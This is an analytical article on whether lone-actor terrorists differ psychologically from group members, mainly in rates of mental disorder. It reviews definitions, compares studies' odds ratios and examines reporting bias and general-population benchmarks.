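# Psychological profiles of lone-actor and group-based political violence

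## What counts as acting alone, and why compare lone attackers with group members?

Political violence is violence used to advance a cause, whether by changing a government, a policy or a society, or by frightening people who stand in the way. Researchers have studied terrorism more than any other form. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) defines it as the use or threat of purposefully shocking violence against civilians or non-combatants to win wide attention, and so to intimidate, coerce or inspire. Organised groups commit most terrorism, but some people attack alone. Researchers have asked whether these people differ psychologically from those who attack with others in how often they have a mental disorder, how isolated they are, what drives them and what they believe.

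How common lone attacks are depends on the place, the period and the way of counting. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij attributed 1.8% of attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010 to lone actors, as Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder report in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. For the United States, *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) attributes 6.5% of all known attacks from 1970 to 2007 to individuals without ties to a group. Their share is 33% for 1995 to 2007, but that figure covers only the 131 incidents with an identified perpetrator.

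Lone attackers are worth comparing with group members because only group members need other people's consent to attack. Somebody has to admit them, trust them with the plan, supply money or explosives and keep quiet, and any of these people can refuse. If lone attackers turn out to be more disturbed or more isolated, one possible reason is that no group would have accepted them. The comparison is also narrower than one with the general public. Because everyone in both samples took part in political violence, a difference between them is less relevant to why people turn to violence at all than to why one radicalised person acts alone and another acts within a group.

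Some people infer from this that if AI lets one person do what used to require recruits, the people who act may be ones no group would have followed. They apply the same reasoning to attempts to seize power.

### Four kinds of attacker

A lone actor plans, prepares and carries out an attack largely independently and is not an active member of an organised group. Schuurman and Carthy use essentially this definition. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", fits it about as well as anyone. He had no known exchanges with other militants, chose his own targets, and built and delivered his own bombs, which killed three people and injured twenty-three over seventeen years.

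A solo actor also attacks alone, but a group has directed, trained or equipped him. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, for example, boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with explosives in his underwear. Nobody else on the plane took part, but he had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, other people had built the device, and after his arrest he reportedly said that al-Qaeda had directed him.

A dyad is two people who plan and carry out an attack together without a wider group, such as the married couple behind the 2015 San Bernardino shooting in California. A group actor takes part in an attack as a member of an organised group or cell, as did each of the nine men who attacked Paris for the Islamic State in November 2015.

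Other writers use these words differently. The Danish security service applies "solo terrorism" to people who attack alone under instruction and to people who once had contact with extremists but attack on their own initiative. It reserves "lone wolf" for someone who has never had contact with a radicalised person. Many researchers now avoid "lone wolf". It began as a term of praise among American white supremacists, and Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues object in *End of the Lone Wolf* (2017) that it implies a cunning and lethality that most of these attackers lack.

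Many real cases are borderline. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, appears in that article as a lone actor who had help. Terry Nichols helped him rent storage space and acquire and build the explosives, so the two men looked like a dyad for most of the preparation. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, also counts as a lone actor there, although he had been a central figure in a jihadist circle called the Hofstadgroup.

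### Alone by degrees

In response to cases like these, Borum and colleagues proposed rating each attack on three scales, which they call loneness, direction and motivation, instead of sorting attackers into types.

Loneness is the extent to which the attacker initiates, plans, prepares and executes the attack without direct help. It ranges from attacks in which nobody else takes part to those in which one or two people assist directly. Borum and colleagues look separately at contact and support. Contact means dealings with other extremists, who may know nothing of the plan. Support can be material (such as money, weapons or training) or expressive (such as agreeing that violence is justified).

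An attacker is directed if a known member of an extremist group gives him any personal instruction on whether to attack, which target to choose or which means to use, and undirected if he receives none. Online propaganda is hard to place on this scale because a video that urges all its viewers to kill may influence one of them without anyone having instructed him personally. Some attackers also seek direction by writing to a known extremist to ask what they should do or whether they may do it.

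The motivation scale runs from attacks driven entirely by a political, social or ideological grievance to attacks in which such a motive is at best unclear and revenge or another personal motive may be involved. Borum and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three scales to judge. Attackers usually have several motives at once, and the cause they announce publicly may not be what motivated them.

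Analysts have often classed both Kaczynski and Abdulmutallab as lone offenders. The two men differ on these scales, most of all on direction, and Borum and colleagues remark that Abdulmutallab was arguably no more "lone" than a typical suicide bomber.

Some evidence suggests that the scales describe attackers better than two categories would. CNA, an American research organisation, studied 319 people who had carried out domestic extremist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, and scored them on affiliation, meaning how closely an attacker is tied to an extremist group or movement. Its 2025 report found that the scores did not cluster at the two ends, as they should if lone and group attackers were distinct kinds of people. Researchers who divide a sample like this into "lone" and "group" are splitting a continuum, and their choice of cutoff can change the results.

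Schuurman and colleagues came to a similar view after studying 125 cases of lone-actor extremism in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. In 78% of these cases, the attacker had encountered outside encouragement or justification for violence, and in just under a third, someone had given concrete help with the preparations. They treat being alone as the result of a process, not a fixed trait. For example, David Copeland, who bombed three places in London in 1999, may have tried to form a neo-Nazi cell before acting alone.

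### Where studies draw the line

Kenyon and colleagues reviewed 109 empirical sources on lone actors and found no agreed definition. Researchers disagree over how many people may take part, how much outside help or past group membership is allowed, and whether the motive has to be political.

The number of people matters most here, because some studies count small cells as lone actors. The FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit included in its study attacks by "one or a few individuals" whom no organised group had directed or influenced. Raffaello Pantucci's much-cited typology of Islamist attackers includes a "Lone Wolf Pack", such as three men who conspired to attack an army barracks in Milan in 2009. Schuurman and colleagues call that phrase an oxymoron. They argue that two people who plan an attack together are already subject to peer pressure, leadership and the tendency of groups to become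 more extreme, and that lone actors are interesting because they lack these influences. That seems right for this comparison, since even in a pair one person has to win the other's consent. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, avoid the problem by sorting 143 convicted attackers into lone actors, dyads and group actors and comparing all three.

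The definition of a lone actor can hide a difference between lone attackers and group members, or create one. If pairs and trios resemble larger groups psychologically, a researcher who counts them as lone actors will understate how far true lone actors differ from group members. A definition as strict as the Danish "lone wolf" admits only people without extremist contacts, so a finding that these people were cut off from other extremists is true by definition. Requiring a clear political motive can also skew the sample. In CNA's data, attackers with unclear ideological motives had weaker ties to extremist groups than the others had, so excluding them removes a disproportionate share of unaffiliated attackers.

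### From "abnormal" to "normal", and then to types

In the 1970s many writers assumed that terrorists were disturbed. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, describe a debate from 1970 to 1990 in which commentators proposed that an underlying disorder, often a personality disorder, caused the violence. Psychopathy was a popular explanation. Corner, Taylor and colleagues, in *Reviewing the links between violent extremism and personality, personality disorders, and psychopathy*, trace that idea mainly to popular culture and to a desire to attribute disorder to people who commit such violence.

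Later studies did not support the idea that terrorists are psychologically abnormal. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw wrote in 1981 that the most obvious trait terrorists shared was their normality. In Northern Ireland, Lyons and Harbinson compared political with non-political murderers in 1986 and found mental illness less often among the political ones. A later review, *Psychopathology in female offenders of terrorism and violent extremism*, urges caution about that result because the 1986 paper gives the number of non-political murderers as 60 when there were 59. That error changes the group's 59% rate of mental illness by about one percentage point, which is hardly enough to overturn the conclusion. Researchers and policymakers eventually dropped the idea of the abnormal terrorist, and some came to think it was unfair to terrorists.

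But the consensus rested largely on members of organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA. Such groups may have turned disturbed applicants away, and the normality of their members is weak evidence about people who never belonged to a group. Even if no disorder explains terrorism in general, disorder could still be common in one kind of terrorist. In *There and back again*, Gill and Corner (2017) also found that later citations consistently misinterpreted the influential literature reviews of 1997 to 2005.

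Lone actors became a separate subject of research around 2010. Kenyon and colleagues searched for work published from 2001 onwards, and all 109 of the sources they kept were published in 2010 or later. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) described the characteristics and earlier behaviour of 119 lone actors, and direct comparisons with group members followed. Researchers' views have since come to differ by type of attacker, and few would now generalise about all terrorists. Several studies report more diagnosed mental illness among lone actors than among group members, though researchers disagree about how much more.

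### Reading the numbers

In this literature, a mental disorder should mean a condition that a qualified professional has diagnosed under standard psychiatric criteria, but often it does not. Much of the research relies on press and court reports, and Sarma and colleagues insist that nobody can reliably infer a disorder from symptoms a newspaper mentions. Without a confirmed diagnosis, a researcher can record at most a suspected disorder or a psychological problem, meaning distress or disturbance that may be just an ordinary reaction to an event such as a bereavement. The figures vary considerably with the definition used. In a European sample of lone actors studied by Liem and colleagues and cited by Sarma and colleagues, 37% showed some indication of mental illness but only 25% had a clinical diagnosis.

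Prevalence is the share of a sample with a condition. Lifetime prevalence counts everyone who has ever had it, while point prevalence counts only those who have it at a given moment, so the lifetime figure for any sample is at least as high. Comparing a lifetime figure for attackers with a point figure for the public can therefore make attackers look more prone to illness even when the two groups have the same rates. A lifetime figure can also include illness that began after a person joined a group or went to prison, in which case it cannot show that the illness came before the violence.

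Researchers often compare two samples using an odds ratio. The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If 40 people in 100 have it, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If 5 in 100 have it in another sample, the odds there are 5/95, or 0.053. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 12.7, although the condition is only eight times as common in the first sample.

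The best-known number in the field is an odds ratio. Emily Corner and Paul Gill's *A false dichotomy* (2015) compares 119 attackers whom they classed as lone actors with a matched sample of group members, and puts the odds of mental illness 13.49 times higher for the lone actors. People often repeat this as "13 times more likely", which is roughly true only when mental illness is rare in both samples. If 3% of group members had a mental illness, an odds ratio of 13.49 would mean that about 29% of lone actors did, a little under ten times the share. If 20% of group members had one, about 77% of lone actors would, a little under four times the share.

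An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Because samples vary by chance, researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the study has not ruled out that lone actors and group members are alike on the trait being measured. Small samples give wide ranges and are often all that is available in this field. Schuurman and Carthy mention earlier comparisons with only 9 and 17 lone actors, and their own compares 45 lone actors with 58 group members.

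## Are mental disorders more common among lone attackers than among group members?

In at least seven studies, researchers have compared the mental health of lone attackers and group members, and each time they found more disorder among those who attacked alone or had weak ties to a group. The odds ratios range from about 3 to more than 20, and in one study the difference just misses statistical significance.

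Christopher Hewitt made the earliest of these comparisons in 2003, with American terrorists of various ideologies. Emily Corner and Paul Gill report in a 2017 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, that he found a mental disorder in 22% of the lone attackers and 8.1% of the group members. They don't give his sample sizes or his criteria for a disorder.

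In *Distinguishing "Loner" Attacks from Other Domestic Extremist Violence*, Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich (2013) kept country, ideology and type of crime constant by studying only far-right extremists who had killed for their beliefs in the United States between 1990 and 2010. Of the 47 who acted alone, 40.4% had a reported history of mental illness, compared with 7.6% of the 92 who did not. These are suspected cases, since a reported history may not include a diagnosis.

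*A false dichotomy*, the source of the 13.49 figure, came next. Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) then argued in *Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist* against treating mental health and terrorism as yes-or-no matters, and divided attackers into more categories. About 40% of their lone actors had a disorder, compared with about 20% of solo actors, just over 5% of people in dyads and under 3% of group members.

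These three studies relied on public sources such as press reports and court documents. Kenyon and colleagues instead coded specialist risk assessment reports on people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. The university's summary, *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), gives rates of 57% for lone actors, 45% for people in pairs and 10% for group actors, using a broad definition that covers mental illness, personality disorder and neurodivergence (conditions such as autism).

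Schuurman and Carthy coded each attacker's mental disorder as present, absent or unknown. Among those whose status was known, 10 of 42 lone actors had a disorder while they were radicalising, compared with 5 of 53 group members. If lone actors and group members had the same rate of disorder, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100 (p = .06), which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100.

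CNA's database includes attacks that appear in the Global Terrorism Database and meet the FBI's definitions of terrorism and domestic violent extremism. It excludes people under 18 and those whose cases ended in an acquittal or mistrial. CNA modelled it loosely on a database of mass shooters and gave priority to psychological history, trauma and life events. Many people with mental health problems are never diagnosed because care is too expensive or too far away, or because they are ashamed to seek it, so CNA combined a broad range of evidence into a single variable. People with a history of such problems had significantly lower affiliation scores. This result does not depend on a cutoff between "lone" and "group", but the variable counts psychological problems as well as disorders.

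| Study | Attackers | Evidence of disorder | Lone actors | Solo actors and dyads | Group members | Odds ratio, lone against group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt, 2003 | United States, various ideologies | Standard not given | 22% | – | 8.1% | 3.2 |
| Gruenewald and colleagues | US far-right killers: 47 lone, 92 group | Suspected; public sources | 40.4% | – | 7.6% | 8.2 (3.1 to 22) |
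| *A false dichotomy* | US and Europe: 119 "lone", 119 group | Suspected; public sources | about 32% | counted as lone | about 3% | 13.49 (4.6 to 39) |
| Corner and colleagues | 153 lone, solo and dyad attackers, plus group members | Described as diagnosed; public sources | about 40% | solo about 20%, dyads about 5% | under 3% | over 20 |
| Kenyon and colleagues | England and Wales: 44 lone, 20 in dyads, 79 group | Wide definition; professional reports | 57% | dyads 45% | 10% | 11.7 (4.5 to 30) |
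| Schuurman and Carthy | Mostly US and Europe: 42 lone, 53 group with known status | Coded yes or no; mostly secondary sources | 23.8% | – | 9.4% | 3.0 (0.9 to 9.6) |
| CNA | 319 US attackers scored on affiliation | Wide composite measure | more problems at low affiliation | – | – | – |

All the odds ratios and intervals in the table except the 13.49 can be calculated from the percentages or counts. The seven studies are not independent. Two come from the same small team and probably share many cases, and an American far-right killer who acted alone in 2005 could appear in most of the others. A companion study, Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich's *Far-Right Lone Wolf Homicides in the United States* (2013), also reports a difference in mental health, but it adds little independent support because it uses the same database as their first study.

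### Four group members

According to Sarma and colleagues, *A false dichotomy* compared 119 lone attackers with 119 group members, and a HuffPost article about the study gives the same number of group members. With samples of that size, 38 mentally ill lone attackers and 4 mentally ill group members would produce the published odds ratio. The odds are 38/81 (0.4691) for the lone attackers and 4/115 (0.0348) for the group members, which gives a ratio of 13.49. Other whole-number counts give that ratio only if more than three-quarters of the lone attackers were ill, which is well above any rate in the table. The counts of 38 and 4 are therefore reconstructed, but fairly reliable.

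In Corner and Gill's samples, 31.9% of lone attackers and 3.4% of group members had a mental disorder, making disorders 9.5 times as common among the lone attackers. Corner and Gill later wrote in their Combating Terrorism Center article that lone attackers were "13.5 times more likely" to have a disorder, which overstates their result by about 40%.

The result depends heavily on those four group members. The 95% interval for an odds ratio comes from its logarithm, whose standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

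√(1/38 + 1/81 + 1/4 + 1/115) = 0.545

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, found by going 1.96 standard errors either side of its logarithm and converting back, is 4.6 to 39. The 1/4 from the four ill group members makes up 84% of the sum under the square root, so most of the uncertainty comes from that small count. If the researchers had overlooked illness in four more group members, the odds ratio would be 6.5.

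*A false dichotomy* may well have missed some mental disorders among group members. Corner's lecture slides, *Terrorism and Psychopathology*, give figures from the autobiographies of 91 terrorists: 11.8% had a mental disorder, 23.1% described psychological distress before they became involved, and 45.9% described it during involvement. If 11.8% of the group members in *A false dichotomy*, or 14 of the 119, had had a disorder, the odds ratio would be about 3.5. Autobiographers are an unusual sample, since they survived and chose to tell their stories, and the researchers sometimes had to infer a disorder from what a writer disclosed. Still, an autobiography is more likely than a news report to mention a depression that never came up in court.

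Clinicians who examined group members in person also found more psychological problems than a 3% rate would suggest. Ariel Merari and his colleagues interviewed and tested Palestinian prisoners, including 15 would-be suicide bombers from organised groups and a comparison group of 12 men jailed for other political violence. They found depressive symptoms in 53% of the would-be bombers and 8% of the comparison group. Symptoms are not diagnoses, the samples are tiny, and prison may have caused some of the distress. But the difference between the two sets of prisoners suggests that rates of psychological problems vary widely within groups, perhaps depending on a member's role.

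The lone-attacker sample also skews the comparison, but in the opposite direction. Of the 119 "lone" attackers, only 87 acted individually and without command links to a group. Another 21 had such links, which makes them closer to solo actors, and 11 worked in dyads. If solo actors and dyads have lower rates of disorder, as Corner, Gill and Mason later found, the 31.9% figure is too low for strictly defined lone actors.

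### What difference does a partner make?

The two studies that treat dyads separately disagree sharply about them. In the 2016 figures, people in dyads resemble group members, with rates of mental disorder of 5% and under 3% respectively. In England and Wales they resemble lone actors, with rates of 45% and 57%. Kenyon and colleagues had only 20 people in dyads, so their 45% is nine people. With a sample that small, the rate could easily have been 30% or 60% by chance, but 5% would have been unlikely. The wider British definition may explain part of the disagreement, but the same definition gave only 10% for group actors.

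If the 2016 figures are right, having to win over one partner is enough to keep most people with mental disorders out of a plot. The British figures imply instead that this requirement excludes hardly anyone, so the low rate among group members must come from something that larger groups do. The evidence does not yet favour either explanation.

The rate for solo actors, about 20%, is consistent with the idea that organisations select whom they train and direct. A small survey by Corner and Gill for the Combating Terrorism Center also fits this idea. It covered 76 people involved in 55 attacks in the West between May 2014 and September 2016, all of which media reports had linked in some way to the Islamic State. The reports mentioned psychological instability in 21 of the attackers (27.6%), but in none of those whom the Islamic State had directed. Excluding the directed plots raises the share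 to 34.4%, which implies that about 15 of the 76 were directed. Several of these men belonged to the network behind the Paris and Brussels attacks, so the 15 are not fully independent cases. Corner and Gill call their results extremely preliminary.

The 2016 study's figure of 40% for lone actors also needs some caution, because the article gives "over 40%" for all 153 lone, solo and dyad attackers together. Both figures can hardly be right if the solo actors and dyads had much lower rates. The diagnoses listed for the whole sample, from schizophrenia (8.5%) to an unspecified sleep disorder (0.7%), add up to about 42%. The "over 40%" figure may count diagnoses rather than people, since some people may have had more than one.

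### Pooling the studies

Sarma and colleagues combined results from 14 samples of lone attackers and, separately, from 23 samples of other terrorists. Because several papers used the same dataset of lone attackers, the researchers removed overlapping samples to avoid counting anyone more than once. From each remaining study they took the most inclusive measure available, preferring psychological problems to suspected disorders and suspected disorders to diagnosed ones.

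The pooled lifetime rate of mental health difficulties was 36.1% for lone attackers (95% interval 29.1% to 43.7%) and 20.5% for the others (95% interval 15.0% to 27.5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002), but it is far smaller than the differences in most of the direct comparisons. These rates give an odds ratio of about 2.2, with mental health difficulties less than twice as common among the lone attackers.

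Part of the reason is that the measure includes psychological distress, which is common in all sorts of people, including members of terrorist groups. Counting it narrows the relative difference. Anton Weenink's two studies of Dutch jihadists who left for Syria, or tried to, show how much the definition matters. The rate was 6% in the first study, which required a clinical diagnosis, and 28% in the second, which did not. Weenink attributed the increase to the change in coding. The gap between these jihadists and a typical lone-actor sample would look large using the first figure and small using the second.

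Some of the 23 "other" samples also mix lone and group attackers, and several of the lone-actor samples include small cells or attackers who had help. Both kinds of mixing tend to hide any difference between lone and group attackers.

Finally, the pooled figures compare results from different studies. Among the samples of other terrorists, about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Those samples include white supremacists, jihadists and QAnon followers, and draw on press reports, police files and prison interviews. So 2.2 is a poor estimate of what one would find by measuring lone and group attackers in the same way, and it is probably too low. It is useful mainly because it shows that the difference does not depend on one or two research teams.

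### Could press coverage have created the gap?

When researchers work from public sources and find no mention of mental illness, they usually count the person as healthy. The rate they measure is then roughly the true rate multiplied by the chance that an illness gets reported. If that chance is higher for lone attackers, their measured rate will be higher even when the true rates are equal. Suppose that 25% of both lone attackers and group members have a disorder, and that public sources mention it for 90% of the ill lone attackers but only 30% of the ill group members. The measured rates would be 22.5% and 7.5%, giving an odds ratio of 3.6, which is larger than the ratio from Hewitt's figures or from Schuurman and Carthy's.

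Gary LaFree and colleagues studied 1,473 American extremists but found information about mental health for only 284 of them. Of those 284, 43% had a mental illness. If everyone else is counted as healthy, the rate falls to 8.4%. The 43% figure is presumably too high, since reporters are more likely to mention a person's mental health when something is wrong with it, and the 8.4% figure is presumably too low.

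Sarma and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. Those that used interviews or closed files, such as police and health records, had a pooled rate of 39.1%, against 21.2% for those that used public sources. The type of source made slightly more difference than whether the attackers were alone. Of the seven papers that drew on closed files, three dealt with lone attackers and four with other terrorists, so the lone-actor gap did not arise because researchers mostly used closed files for lone attackers and newspapers for everyone else.

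Unequal press attention is the more serious worry. Reporters can spend weeks on the life of one man who attacked alone, but when nine men attack together, the coverage is divided among them and the organisation that sent them. Corner and Gill warn in their Combating Terrorism Center article that research has made this worse. Now that studies have linked lone attacks with mental disorder, the media often look into a lone attacker's mental health early on.

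The resulting evidence can be very thin. After Numan Haider stabbed two counterterrorism officers in Melbourne in 2014, reports described his erratic behaviour and how his family had urged him to see a counsellor. Corner and Gill think the family was more likely worried about his radicalisation than about his mental health. When Martin Couture-Rouleau drove into two soldiers in Quebec the same year, neighbours called him "depressed", but no confirmed diagnosis exists. Even expert evidence can be hard to classify. At the inquest into the 2014 siege at a Sydney café, counsel summarised the view of a psychiatrist advising the inquest that the attacker, Man Haron Monis, had personality disorders but no mental illness. He would count as a case in some of these studies but possibly not in others.

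This feedback cannot explain the older results, because Hewitt published in 2003 and the killings that Gruenewald and colleagues studied ended in 2010, when research on lone actors was only beginning. Unequal reporting is also unlikely to explain all of the largest differences. To get 38 ill lone attackers and 4 ill group members from equal true rates, public sources would have to include every illness among the lone attackers and miss about nine in ten among the group members. In LaFree's data, information was missing for 81% of people. If group members were that badly documented and lone attackers perfectly documented, equal rates would produce about a fivefold difference in shares, well short of the 9.5-fold difference between 38 and 4. The difference among the far-right killers is also about fivefold, so the same extreme assumption could just about explain it. But the assumption is less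 plausible for them, because everyone in that sample was involved in a killing, which usually gets both press coverage and a police investigation, while LaFree's dataset includes people who did nothing violent.

Sarma and colleagues rated 50 of the 51 papers they assessed as having a high risk of bias. Failing any one of ten items was enough for that rating, so the number sounds worse than it is. A study in which trained psychiatrists assessed prisoners in Baghdad failed only the item on whether the paper offered a theory of how mental health might lead to terrorism. The ratings of individual papers are more informative. *A false dichotomy* did badly on six items, including how its researchers identified disorders and how they handled missing information. The far-right study did badly on three, two of them about missing information. The one paper that passed every item was about European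 jihadists and did not compare lone with group attackers.

### The comparisons with better safeguards

The strongest evidence that the gap is real comes from a study of England and Wales by Kenyon and colleagues, who had the same kind of professional report on every attacker and so did not rely on press coverage. The difference they found was as large as in most of the press-based studies. By their figures, about 25 of 44 lone actors and 8 of 79 group actors had a mental disorder, an odds ratio of 11.7.

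Their sample includes only people convicted in court, so it leaves out those who died in their attacks. It also covers 1983 to 2021, a period in which lone attacks became more prominent and group attacks less so. The lone actors are therefore more recent on average, and British professionals have become much readier to recognise autism and similar conditions since the 1980s. Earlier assessors may have missed these conditions in more of the group members. This could inflate the difference, though the effect would have to be very strong to turn equal rates into 57% and 10%. Comparing attackers sentenced in the same decade would test this explanation.

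Ideology also complicates the comparison, because right-wing attackers in this sample more often acted alone or in pairs, while Islamists more often acted in groups. Even among lone attackers, rates of disorder vary with ideology. In the *Bombing Alone* sample, 25% of those inspired by al-Qaeda had a diagnosed disorder, compared with 52% of those with a single-issue cause such as opposition to abortion. A difference between ideologies can therefore be mistaken for a difference between lone and group attackers. The American far-right study best addresses this problem, because everyone in it came from the same broad movement and the gap between lone and group attackers was still large.

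Schuurman and Carthy were the most open about missing information. They excluded three lone actors and five group members whose mental health they could not establish. Counting all eight as healthy barely changes the odds ratio, which stays at about 3.0. If the five group members were ill and the three lone actors healthy, it would drop to 1.4, because the result depends on so few cases. For 82% of their attackers, they had only secondary sources, such as press reports.

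They also recorded whether a disorder was present before radicalisation began. Nine of 38 lone actors and 5 of 53 group members had one, almost the same shares as during radicalisation. The numbers are small, and the difference again just misses significance (p = .06). But most of the difference in this sample existed before radicalisation, which is evidence against the idea that it arises because radicalising or preparing an attack alone makes people ill.

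Despite their disagreements, the four studies for which confidence intervals can be calculated are compatible with one another, because all four intervals include odds ratios between 4.6 and 9.6. If 10% of group members had a disorder, roughly the British figure, ratios in that range would mean that between 34% and 52% of lone actors had one. However, the intervals account only for chance, not for unequal reporting or for illnesses that nobody recorded in group members. Either problem would mean that the true ratio is smaller than estimated.

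## How do lone attackers compare with the general public and with other killers?

If lone attackers have a higher rate of mental disorders than group members, that could mean the rate is unusually high among lone attackers, unusually low among group members, or both. To find out, researchers need to compare both rates with the rate in the general public.

Sarma and colleagues take their figure for the general public from a 2014 meta-analysis by Steel and colleagues, who estimated that 29.2% of people worldwide have a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The pooled rate for lone attackers, 36.1%, is somewhat higher, but its confidence interval starts at 29.1% and so just includes the public's rate. The pooled rate for other terrorists is 20.5%, and its interval ends at 27.5%, below the public's rate.

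In some direct comparisons, group members differ from the general public much more than lone attackers do. In *A false dichotomy*, lone attackers' odds of having a mental disorder were only 1.14 times the public's, while the public's odds were 11.9 times those of group members. Multiplying the two gives roughly the published ratio of 13.49 between lone attackers and group members, so nearly all of that ratio comes from how few people with a disorder Corner and Gill found in groups.

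### A rough benchmark

The comparison with the public has errors in both directions. The 36.1% for lone attackers includes undiagnosed psychological problems, whereas Steel's 29.2% for the public counts only people who met the criteria for a disorder in a structured interview. This inflates the attackers' rate relative to the public's, because distress is far more common than disorder. In a British study of 6,714 people born in 1958, about half had been distressed in childhood, adulthood or both.

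On the other hand, survey interviewers ask everyone about symptoms, so they find illnesses, such as untreated depression, that press and court reports would probably miss. Steel and colleagues also covered only mood, anxiety and substance use disorders, not schizophrenia or autism.

A fair benchmark would match the attackers by age, sex, country and period. Steel's figure covers both sexes, while terrorist samples are on average about 90% male. Rates of mental disorder can also change over time. *Are common mental disorders more persistent over time?* reports that in Dutch surveys, the share of people with an anxiety disorder in the past year rose from 10.1% in 2007–2009 to 15.6% in 2019–2022, and the share with a mood disorder rose from 6.0% to 10.8%. If other countries have seen similar increases, Steel's 29.2% is too low a benchmark for recent attackers.

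Sarma and colleagues conclude that even lone attackers' rates of mental disorder are "broadly in line with what is expected in the general population". Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *The Base Rate Study*. They surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe through a website that pays research participants, and 26.2% reported a mental disorder. The 125 lone attackers in their records were significantly more likely than the survey respondents to have a diagnosed disorder.

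That comparison is also rough, because members of the public described themselves, while the attackers' records came from press and court reports, which leave out a lot. Broken promises and money problems were more common in the public's self-reports than in the attackers' records, probably because reporters seldom write about them. But reporters do write about mental illness, so the attackers' disorders are probably undercounted less.

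The low rate of mental disorder among group members is less certain than it looks. In *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances*, Duits and colleagues used forensic mental health reports on convicted terrorists in Europe and found that about half of the people with a report had a disorder. Among those who had committed their crimes with others, 77% of the younger offenders and 69% of the adults had at least some symptoms or traits of a disorder. About a third of the offenders had no report, and courts presumably order reports more often for people who seem unwell. Yet even if nobody without a report had a disorder, about a third of all the offenders, lone and group together, would have had one, which is no lower than the rate among the general public.

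Lone attackers probably have mental disorders somewhat more often than the general public, while group members have them less often in most records.

### Which disorders?

The overall rate hides large differences between diagnoses. In Corner, Gill and Mason's sample of 153 lone actors, solo actors and people in dyads, 8.5% (13 people) had schizophrenia, compared with about 1% of the public. Delusional disorder (fixed false beliefs without most of the other symptoms of schizophrenia) and autism were also more common than in the public, at 2.0% and 3.3% respectively. Kasinathan and Parsons (2024), in *Radicalisation in adolescents*, cite similar figures for lone actors and note that all three conditions were also more common among lone actors than among group members.

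The schizophrenia finding is the firmest of these. The figure for delusional disorder is based on three people and the one for autism on five. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* also cites tentative evidence of autism in six of 75 mass shooters, about eight times the usual rate.

Depression (7.2%) and anxiety disorders (1.3%) were less common in Corner, Gill and Mason's sample than in the public. This doesn't show that lone attackers are unusually free of them, because both often go unrecorded. Schizophrenia is more likely to be recorded because it often leads to hospital admissions, medication and court reports.

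Police files show a similar pattern. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, covers 49 people who carried out or planned attacks in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015. Police analysts had coded the cases from intelligence reports, interviews with case officers and, where they existed, psychological reports. Of the 49, 32.7% had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, 12.2% had a mood disorder and 10.2% had schizophrenia. The schizophrenia figure is based on only five people and has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 22%, but even the low end is well above 1%. The sample includes people who acted in pairs as well as alone, and some of them may well also be among Corner, Gill and Mason's 153.

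Lone attackers' reported rate of "any disorder" is close to the public's because it combines a large excess of schizophrenia, which is rare and severe, with an apparent shortage of common disorders. Even so, about nine in ten of the attackers in both samples had no diagnosis of schizophrenia.

### Murderers and mass killers

Comparing lone attackers with other violent people can help show whether mental disorder is linked to political violence in particular. Liem and colleagues compared 98 European lone actors, some of whom had attacked in twos or threes, with 300 people who had committed ordinary homicides. Of the lone actors, 37% showed some indication of mental illness. So did 47 of the homicide offenders, but the study had no mental health information on 202 of them.

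The result depends on how those 202 people are counted. Sarma and colleagues counted them all as healthy, which puts the murderers' rate of mental illness at 15.7% and the odds ratio at 3.13, with more illness among the lone actors. Liem and colleagues left them out, which puts the murderers' rate at 48%. The odds ratio is then about 0.63, with more illness among the murderers, but its 95% interval (0.36 to 1.1) includes 1. The study therefore cannot show which group had more mental illness.

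People who join terrorist groups seem to have fewer mental disorders than other offenders. In France, Bronsard and colleagues assessed 15 minors convicted of associating with jihadist terrorists and 101 teenagers held for other offences. The other offenders had about 20 times the odds of having a disorder. In Iraq, Dhumad and colleagues found antisocial personality disorder less often among 160 convicted terrorists, who included both lone and group offenders, than among 65 murderers (odds ratio 0.51). Neither result shows that terrorists are healthier than the public, and the Iraqi terrorists were more likely than people in the community to have had conduct disorder, a pattern of serious rule-breaking and aggression, as children.

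Mass murderers are a closer match for lone attackers, since both usually plan a public attack and carry it out alone. In *Similar crimes, similar behaviors?*, Gill, Silver and colleagues (2021) compared 71 American lone-actor terrorists with 115 people who had committed public mass murders alone. They found no significant difference on more than 80% of over 180 variables, and they argue that the two are not distinct types of offender. However, with samples of this size, a trait found in about 30% of the attackers would have to differ by about 14 percentage points between the groups to reach significance, so the 80% could include many real but moderate differences.

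Sarma and colleagues give odds ratios for mental disorder from three comparisons of lone-actor terrorists with mass shooters or similar attackers. All three are around 0.7, which would mean slightly less disorder among the terrorists, but each interval includes 1, so there may be no difference.

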